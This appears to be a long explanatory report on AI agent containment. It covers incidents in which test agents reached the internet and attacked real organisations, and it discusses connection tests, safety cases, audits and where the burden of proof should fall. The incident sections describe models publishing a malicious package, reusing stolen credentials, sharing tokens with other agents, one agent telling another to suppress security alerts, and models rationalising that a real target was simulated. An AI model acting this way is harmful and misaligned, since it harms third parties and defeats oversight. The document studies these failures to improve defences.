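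OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully reliable, and that operators need several independent ones to prevent an attack, detect it and limit the damage. Suppose three controls each have a 10% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that all three also depend on one shared service, which has a 5% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail becomes:

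0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or about 5.1%

The shared service makes a total failure about 50 times as likely. These figures are illustrative, and real agents search for failures instead of waiting for them to happen by chance. In July, Artifactory was this kind of shared service, because both the limit on internet access and the separation between agents depended on it.

A well-behaved model can be an additional control. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, its production software and instructions made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That reduction would help greatly, but it might not be enough on its own when many agents share their discoveries. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and even 1% of that number is seven agents. A single agent found the Hugging Face tokens and posted them for the others.

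Monitoring also has to be independent of the systems it watches, so operators need to keep all agents away from its credentials and from the controls that stop a run. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. In the October 2026 case described earlier, one agent told another to suppress security alerts.

Hugging Face's own detection was the control that worked best during the attack. It did not depend on Artifactory or OpenAI's staff, and it led Hugging Face to cut off the agents six days before the alert that made OpenAI stop its tests.

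## Test environments that were wrongly connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the test machines had a live internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew about, so the models did not have to defeat a sandbox.

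The contractor that built the environments for these tests was Irregular, the security company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra. In each environment, a model had to break into a machine at a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not limit where it could look for the text.

This was a misconfiguration, meaning the boundary differed from what its operators intended or believed. The models used a connection that was already open, although Fortune headlined its report *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). They then entered the organisations' systems by simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had exploited an unknown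 flaw to get online. Containment still failed in Anthropic's tests, because the tests affected organisations that the intended boundary should have protected.

### What Anthropic's review found

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. The incidents involved six runs, and Claude attacked the same organisation in four of them.

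On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its report. A lack of outside complaints is therefore weak evidence that a test stayed contained. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the disclosure, adds that the party that caused the harm held the main records and reviewed them only after an unrelated event.

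The first search, which an AI agent carried out in July, also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs.

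Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found no other case of similar or greater severity, but this doesn't establish how many less severe cases there were. The result also depends on one Claude model judging the conduct of others.

### Why the rate is not an escape rate

The July figures give a rate of:

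6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.000043, or about 4 in 100,000

The machines in these six runs had no working network boundary, so the runs don't measure how often Claude escapes from a sandbox that is working as designed.

The rate combines two unknown quantities. Let c be the share of the runs that had a live connection, and let h be the chance that a model with a live connection breaks into a real system. Then:

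c × h ≈ 0.000043

Anthropic's July report gives neither c nor h. If 1,000 of the runs had a live connection, h would be 0.6% (6/1,000), but if only 60 did, it would be 10% (6/60). An operator needs h to judge how dangerous an open connection is, and the published rate is consistent with both values.

Finding no break-ins in the 141,006 runs would have been just as misleading. The 3/n rule would have put the upper bound on the break-in rate at about 2 in 100,000, even though the machines were connected to the internet. The rule only holds for independent runs, and these were not independent, because a misconfiguration affects every run that uses the same environment.

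The rate also depends on which runs Anthropic chose to count. Seven runs among 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 in 100 million, almost 3,000 times lower. The rate is lower because the wider search included huge numbers of transcripts from other kinds of work, not because the test environments were any safer.

### How three models responded to real targets

The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved different models. Anthropic later reran parts of each incident with altered evidence to see whether the model would behave differently.

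| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| How it reached a real organisation | The fictional target had the same name as a real company's site | It published a malicious package that real systems installed | It could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others |
| Response to signs that the target was real | Recognised that the company was real and continued | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation and continued | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
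| Effect outside the test | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Ran code on 15 systems and entered a security vendor's database | Broke into one company's application |
| Behaviour in the later reruns | Attacked much less often when clues showed it had no authorisation | Stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous | Continued the attack in most reruns |

Mythos 5 made the most elaborate effort. It found instructions at the fictional company for developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It then published a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the public library of Python software, so that the company's machines would install it. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One was a security vendor's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the vendor's systems.

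Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. In July Anthropic took such statements to reflect what the models believed and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. Its tests suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

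The internal research model behaved best, but it had already broken into a company's application by the time it stopped, and the reruns suggest that its stopping was partly luck. Containment has to hold whatever the model does. If Irregular had replaced the model with a simple program that attacked every address it could find, this network would have let the program reach real companies, while a sealed network would have blocked it.

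In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models always stated first, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Even at 30%, the chance of at least one severely harmful action in ten independent runs would be about 97%.

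### What Meta, Google and Irregular said

On 5 August Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside service during an Irregular test. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote a Meta spokesman who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular had found the breach and told Meta. An unnamed source told Griffin and Metz that OpenAI's models had also hacked an institution's website, during the same Irregular evaluation in which Anthropic's were caught.

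Irregular's spokesperson said the Meta case had the same cause as Anthropic's and "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That fairly describes how the model got online, but it does not make the consequences minor. The Information reported that the model changed the victim's internal environment, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

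Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, again during an Irregular test. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model guessed a password. In the other two, it found login details in public repositories, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

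Google saw no need to announce the breaches itself. Its reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), were that Gemini had stopped each time before doing further damage and that the safety checks had worked as intended. Google also told the Wall Street Journal that it did not count the incidents as misalignment, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

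Gemini stopped only after it had entered real companies' systems, so the network boundary had already failed. Google is therefore wrong to treat the model's restraint as containment. Google did not name the model or the companies, so outsiders cannot easily check that the breaches caused no harm. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to the tests.

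Irregular said it had notified all the affected laboratories in late July and had since fixed every known problem on its side. In August it published a post-mortem that blamed human oversight and defended its containment technology, according to the security vendor Security Arsenal's blog post *AI Sandbox Escapes at Irregular* (2026). Whether the technology failed or someone set it up wrongly matters to an engineer choosing sandbox software, but much less to a client, who needs the finished environment to be sealed.

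### Each side relied on the other

Meta attributed the error to Irregular. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* also attributed the error in Anthropic's incidents to Irregular, but Anthropic described only a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. It said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. In these statements, none of the companies said who had agreed to check that the environments were sealed.

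The misunderstanding was possible because Anthropic's prompt and Irregular's network each looked normal on its own, and noticing the mismatch required comparing them. Some cybersecurity tests need the internet. Irregular argued in its post-mortem that realistic tests require it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI deliberately turned on internet access for the July tests described earlier, which was its standard practice at the time. Other tests are sealed, and in those it is normal to tell the model that it has no internet access.

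Apparently nobody checked that the test environments were sealed. Most likely, Anthropic trusted Irregular to supply a sealed environment, while Irregular trusted its clients to know what they had ordered and to notice any fault. The companies have not published enough to confirm this. But the same fault affected several large laboratories, and Anthropic says neither company knew of it until Anthropic's own review in July, about six months after the earliest known incident.

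The prompt's false statement that the model had no internet access made the fault more dangerous, because a model that has no reason to expect internet access can treat a real company as part of the exercise. Anthropic based that statement on an assurance about the network that nobody had tested.

### Checks that would have exposed the connection

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the test environment's configuration. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before each evaluation. By default, the only outside connection allowed is to the service that runs the model.

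An outbound connection test is the most direct way to do this. For a sealed environment, it could work as follows:

1. Start the environment with exactly the settings that the real run will use.
2. From every machine in it, try to reach a public website by name and another by its numerical address. Both attempts should fail. The second matters because a machine that cannot look up names may still be able to connect.
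3. From the agent's machine, connect to the simulated target and to the service that runs the model. Both attempts should succeed. If they fail, the test program may be broken, and its failure to reach the internet means little.
4. Cancel the run if any result differs from the written list, and keep the results with the run's records.

The test has to cover every machine because the misconfiguration also gave internet access to machines that Claude reached during the exercise. The test takes little time compared with the affected runs, which each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Repeating it before every run, instead of once per evaluation, would also catch changes made between runs.

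Step 3 also helps because agents often look for other routes when a task cannot be solved. The internal research model started scanning the internet when it could not reach its target, and Opus 4.7 had similar difficulty. Anthropic therefore now asks its partners to confirm that each task is solvable.

A connection test checks only the routes that its author thought of. It would have found Irregular's open connection, but probably not the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in a package service. So Anthropic also wants partners to have the model try to escape before the evaluation. It wants this attempt closely supervised and made without internet access, with the model instructed to stop and report if it succeeds.

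Two of Anthropic's other rules apply during the run. The first is that the prompt should give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access. An instruction remains correct if the network is misconfigured, although the model may still disobey it. The second is that partners should monitor each run live and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope. That monitoring should include network traffic. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads transcripts after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it wrongly concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. An alarm triggered by any connection to a public address would avoid this mistake because it doesn't rely on the model's reasoning.

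Someone also has to be responsible for the boundary. The laboratory and the contractor could name one person in writing who approves the list of expected connections, receives the test results and can stop a run. Lowenstein Sandler also suggests contracts that require notice of any incident that starts in a contractor's environment and reaches someone else's. The three organisations in Anthropic's report may have had no contract with either company, and liability to them is a separate legal question.

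A laboratory whose agent can run commands in a contractor's environment can usually run a connection test there too, without special access to the contractor's network. The laboratory can do this check itself even when the contractor has a named owner.

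## Safety cases, audits and outside checks

A connection test can show that a sandbox has no direct route to the internet. An operator deciding whether to start an agent also needs to know about its credentials, its monitoring and the services it can reach. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could write one.

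### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims and explains why together they establish it. Evidence, such as test results, proofs, expert judgement and written procedures, supports the smallest claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, including the model, its safeguards and who can use it. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a gap in the case counts against the developer.

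If T is the objective and C₁ to Cₙ are the smaller claims, a reviewer has to check that:

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ⟹ T

Here ∧ means "and". The reviewer then checks whether the evidence supports each claim. Even if every claim is true, the argument can fail because its author overlooked a way out. Small doubts also add up. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of five independent claims, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

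One sample objective in Buhl and colleagues is to keep the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. By the 3/n bound, showing this from observation alone would take about 30 million event-free years, so a safety case with such an objective has to rely mostly on its argument about the design.

Engineers used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not make developers examine the safety of their whole system. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways now often have to approve a safety case before they grant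 a licence.

A safety case lets the developer choose the methods that suit the system, which helps when the technology changes faster than rules can. But approval depends on the reviewer's judgement, and outsiders may not get to see the document. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Some critics say they create false confidence.

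A containment case argues that controls around a model prevent harm whatever the model attempts. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to argue instead that the model lacked the ability to cause serious harm. Lack of ability is now a weak argument that a sandbox will hold, since Claude Mythos Preview escaped in most of its runs on SandboxEscapeBench.

### A containment case for one coding agent

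Suppose a software company wants an agent to repair failing tests overnight, with nobody watching. The agent runs in a small virtual machine with a copy of one project. The machine can connect only to the service that runs the model and to a store of software packages that staff filled in advance. When the agent finishes, it queues a proposed change for a developer to read in the morning. The company, dates and figures are illustrative.

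The top claim could be:

*From 1 March to 31 May, under configuration 12, a hijacked agent cannot read or change anything outside its virtual machine, apart from calling the model, fetching stored packages and adding a proposed change to the queue. If this fails, the company will stop the agent within 15 minutes.*

The main claim covers the boundary, the adversary, the configuration and the period. Five sub-claims support it. Each has a defeater, a finding that would overturn the sub-claim even if the evidence for it looked sound.

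| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Code isolation:** code in the virtual machine cannot reach the host | The hypervisor's patch record, a check for known configuration mistakes, and supervised escape attempts by the same model with the same tools | In one attempt, the agent reads a marked test file on the host |
| **Egress:** the machine can reach only the two services, and neither passes traffic on | A connection test before every run, and an audit of what each service could reach when the company approved the case | The package store fetches an outside address that the agent chose |
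| **Credentials:** the agent's only token can submit changes to one project and expires when the job ends | The token's recorded rights, a search of the machine for other keys, and attempts to use the token elsewhere | The search finds a publishing key in an old project file |
| **Detection:** a forbidden action alerts an engineer within 5 minutes | Staged violations at random times, recorded in logs that the agent cannot change | One staged violation causes no alert |
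| **Shutdown:** the engineer, or a timer if nobody answers, stops the machine and cancels the token within 10 minutes of the alert | Drills, including at night, after which staff try the cancelled token | The token still works |

Similar failures have already happened. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service, and Cline's exposed token still worked after the company said it had finished replacing it.

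The escape attempts alone cannot support the isolation claim. Even after 300 failed attempts, the real escape rate could be as high as 1% per run. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape in the 92 nights from March to May would be about 60%. The patch record and the configuration check must therefore provide much of the support.

The 15-minute limit is ambitious. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alert, so a pause could take an hour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring models this way adds 20% to the computing needed to run them. The company in the example would also have to explain why 15 minutes is short enough, since a hijacked agent can copy a lot of data in that time.

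Most of the escapes that Pillar Security reported relied on a trusted program outside the sandbox, and a reviewer who knew this would notice a similar gap in the safety case. If the company's build server automatically tests every proposed change, it will run the agent's code before any developer has read it, so the top claim could be false even if all five sub-claims were true. The case needs a sixth sub-claim, that nothing outside a sandbox runs a proposed change until a developer has approved it. To check this, staff could submit a harmless change that tries to leave a mark on the build server.

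### How a configuration change invalidates the case

On 10 April a repair fails because the store lacks a package. An engineer changes the store's settings so that it downloads missing packages from the internet on request, while the virtual machine stays unchanged.

The egress sub-claim is now false, because a hijacked agent could send out the project's code by putting it in an address and asking the store to fetch that address. The connection test would still pass, and an alarm on the machine's connections would not go off, because the machine itself can still connect only to the same two services.

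The evidence about isolation and credentials is still sound, but it is not enough to support the top claim, which depends on every sub-claim. There may have been no leak so far, but the company no longer has a good reason to believe that a leak is impossible.

Buhl and colleagues recommend that the scope state which changes require an updated case. For the overnight agent, these must include changes to the machine and to any service it can reach. The company could enforce this by programming the harness to start only if the settings of the machine, store and token all match configuration 12. Otherwise, the engineer would have to undo the change or get a new case approved.

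A safety case can also go out of date without anyone changing a setting, for example when someone discovers a flaw in the hypervisor or users find better ways to prompt the model. The sample case in Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompts and tools, and requires a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. A new model can make earlier escape tests worthless much sooner, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy simulation suggests.

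### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent in training got past its internet filter, OpenAI proposed a similar discipline for its own industry. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star", but it concedes that a case for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

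The technical guidelines cover three areas, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- **Alignment training.** Agents and people check the training data, and developers adjust the grading so that it penalises cheating. Developers also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for blocking a run.
- **Containment.** Partly trained versions of the model try to break the sandbox and the infrastructure around it. Developers also attack every service the model could touch, such as a store of internet material.
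- **Monitoring.** Storage that nobody can overwrite holds the agents' transcripts. A live system alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically.

Each of these addresses something that went wrong before or during the Hugging Face intrusion, such as training that rewarded probing, the shared package service and the altered transcripts.

Several senior managers would judge each case, and any of them could veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them a reason to take the case seriously but also to want it approved.

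When several people hold vetoes, one sceptic among them can stop a run, but everyone on that list works for OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and some technical staff. He credits the guidelines with asking for written dissents and pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. He doubts that the whole list would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants prevented attempts to count as incidents.

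OpenAI has since put parts of the proposal into practice. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing, which OpenAI's strongest models had tried to break. The post sorts the models' findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. A containment case requires finding such problems before an attacker does, but OpenAI was again examining its own boundary.

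On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which leaves open how often either happens.

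Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further around the start of December by proposing that every company show it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. OpenAI left open who would enforce this. It favours basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values it publishes because they come from internal code. If only the company can measure its models' progress, it would also control when it has to produce a safety case.

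A shared standards body might help. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

### Paper safety and confirming evidence

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers rely on the reputation of safety cases without adopting enough of the method. Buhl and colleagues, among others, justify safety cases partly by their use in industries such as nuclear power. But if AI developers leave out the techniques those industries use, the industries' experience gives little reason to expect the same benefit.

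Feakins and colleagues say the main thing missing from many AI safety cases is evidence from the system's whole life. These cases argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers base their safety argument on careful decisions throughout development as well as on tests. Buhl and colleagues describe an AI safety case that developers start during design and update after release, but Feakins and colleagues find the discussion brief.

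OpenAI's proposal addresses part of this criticism because it applies during training, but The Indian Express notes that it covers neither internal use nor public release. Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for each stage because decisions in one stage affect the risks in another. OpenAI's later reviews cover all three stages, but separate reviews do not necessarily form a single argument.

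They also criticise safety cases that link a claim directly to evidence without arguing why the evidence is sufficient. One published sketch does this for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The overnight agent's case would make the same mistake if it cited 300 clean attempts as evidence that the agent cannot escape, without arguing why those attempts are enough.

A safety case done badly becomes what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development, about risks as well as safeguards.

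The concern about reasoning is serious, because the people who write a case usually want the system to run. They may choose tests that it will pass, even without intending to mislead anyone. The weight of a passed test depends on this ratio:

chance of passing if the claim is true ÷ chance of passing if the claim is false

After the engineer's change on 10 April, the connection test from the virtual machine passes whether or not the store forwards traffic. The chance of a pass if the store is safe, divided by the chance of a pass if it forwards traffic, is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so the test is no evidence that the store is safe, even if the company repeats it every night. A better test is to try to fetch an outside address through the store. If this test always passes when the store is safe and misses the fault one time in ten, its ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. A reviewer who had thought there was a 50% chance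 that the store was safe should raise that to about 91% after a pass. An author who wants approval has little reason to replace the first test with the second.

### Independent review, stated defeaters and retesting

Someone other than the author of a safety case can look for tests the system might fail. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of the developer's organisation write, review and attack the case. Reviewers should also reproduce some of the evidence. For the overnight agent, a reviewer could run the connection test without telling the team that operates the machine.

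Writing down a safety case's defeaters in advance makes them harder to explain away. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff decided that it was normal in a hacking test for agents to use the package service as a message board. That conclusion would have been harder to reach if a safety case had already listed this behaviour as a reason to stop.

Such a list contains only failures that someone thought of, and several minor failures can combine into a serious one. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Anyone who assessed each flaw separately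 for a safety case might have dismissed both.

Continual retesting can catch changes that nobody reported. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to track the figures a safety case depends on and update the case when they change. If a company claims that its detection system will send an alert within 5 minutes, for example, it should keep staging violations and record every delay. Retesting cannot make up for a poorly chosen test, as the connection test shows, so the tests also need review.

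All of this takes staff time, and a small company may not have anyone independent enough to do the review. It could instead hire a tester for a few days to try to produce each of the six defeaters, including the one for proposed changes.

### What outside checkers can see

Outside checks differ in how much the checker can see and whether the checker tests anything.

| Check | Access | Who pays | What the checker examines |
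|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted tester | Whatever the contract allows | The company that hires the tester | The running system |
| Government tester, such as CAISI | Early and released versions of a product, under a voluntary agreement | Normally the government | The running system |
| Embedded evaluator | Agreed models, data, records and staff | OpenAI supplies computing and tools; fees are unclear | Models and documents within an agreed scope |
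| Auditor | Records, interviews and samples | Usually the company under audit | Mainly documents, with some checks of the system |
| Guidelight's grading, August 2026 | Published containment plans | Grading public plans requires no payment from the company | Documents only |
| Layer-by-layer sandbox score | Public disclosures, when its proposer scored OpenAI | Anyone can apply the scale without a fee | Only documents in OpenAI's case, but an operator could score a running system |

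A contracted tester can attack the real boundary, but the contract determines what the tester looks for. A laboratory that hires a tester may also need to check the tester's own environment, as the misconfigured networks at Irregular showed.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a company temporarily and can see material that it would not publish. In a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and the devices they used stayed in the building.

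METR and Redwood found several flaws, including one that could have let agents keep many actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

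In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and partly trained models, depending on the evaluation. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

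The scopes are narrow. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes them in detail:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope.
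- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Its material includes safety case documentation.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

None of these assessments focuses mainly on the sandbox or the network boundary, although those are what failed in July and September. thezvi also points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Audits normally check this, whether they are voluntary or required by law.

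Access to staff has drawn the most criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

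These restrictions matter for containment because important warnings may appear only in conversations. For example, an evaluator who saw only a formal safety case might not have learned that in May an OpenAI team noticed an agent was online without permission.

The rules on publication are better than they were in the summer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

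Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face intrusion. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the company cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were connected to raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

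### Grades and scores from documents

Guidelight could grade the companies' containment plans without their permission because the plans were published. Such grades can show what a plan omits, such as a shutdown procedure, but not whether a promised procedure works. A published document also may not cover the relevant system. The risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. The July agents were running in a research environment, so a good grade for that document would have provided little information about the boundary they crossed.

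Coder's chief executive has proposed a more specific sandbox score, made up of seven ratings from 0 to 4, which helps operators notice a neglected part of a sandbox. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but operators could score their own sandboxes with much better information than he had about OpenAI's.

Averaging the seven scores would be a mistake, because a sandbox with 4 for six parts and 0 for its network boundary would average about 3.4 even though hostile code inside could send data anywhere. The lowest score is a better warning, but it can still miss a dependency that several parts share, such as OpenAI's package service. An operator using the scale should therefore record, for each part, the services it depends on and the test that supports its score.

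## Who must show containment before an agent runs

Safety cases and audits cost money, and a company can usually skip them unless a law, a contract or its own promise requires them. A law can require the developer to show that an agent is contained before it runs, or let the agent run until a regulator shows that it is dangerous. The side with the burden of proof must produce evidence and loses if it is insufficient. Where the law places that burden therefore decides whether an agent may run when the evidence is weak, as it often is for sandboxes.

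### Proof of safety or proof of danger

Wasil and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that the burden of proof should fall on the developer. A regulator would list the main kinds of risk and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that their work keeps each risk below its limit. The example limits include 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI systems and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. The proposal does not specify whether these limits apply per year, per model or per test.

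The proposal borrows from older industries. In the United States, the designer of a nuclear reactor has to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electronic safety systems, defines a failure as "incredible" if its chance is below 1 in 10 million a year. Even crib makers often have to provide evidence of safety.

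These comparisons support the principle more than they support the numbers. Reactor engineers can combine known failure rates for pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for an agent that searches for flaws. Wasil and colleagues treat poor understanding as a source of risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that unexpected damage on earlier flights was a warning, and that surviving it once did not make the next flight safe. OpenAI's staff had a warning of this kind in May 2026, when they saw that an agent was online without permission.

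The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence. Only OpenAI could see how its package service was connected, and two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed the intrusion. Also, if a regulator must show danger first, a developer that never checks its network is better off than one that checks and finds a fault, because it has no incriminating evidence to hand over.

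The main drawback is that proof may be unaffordable or impossible. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to escapes per test run, the 3/n bound would require about 300,000 independent runs without an escape. At $168 each, as on AISI's simulated network, those runs would cost about $50 million. Developers would have to rely on arguments about design instead, and the regulator would need experts to judge those arguments. A university group might also have to wait as long for approval of a harmless experiment as a large company would for a dangerous one.

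People who would put the burden of proof on the regulator can point out that most runs harm nobody and that nobody can prove a run is completely safe. Containment research also depends on running agents that try to escape, so a strict requirement to prove containment first could delay the tests that reveal weak sandboxes. The main drawback of putting the burden on the regulator is that the regulator usually learns of a danger only after someone has been harmed.

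Lawmakers could instead make the required evidence depend on the possible harm. Let p be the chance that a run causes harm, H the cost of that harm and D the cost of waiting until the developer has removed the risk. Starting now makes sense only if:

p × H < D, or p < D/H

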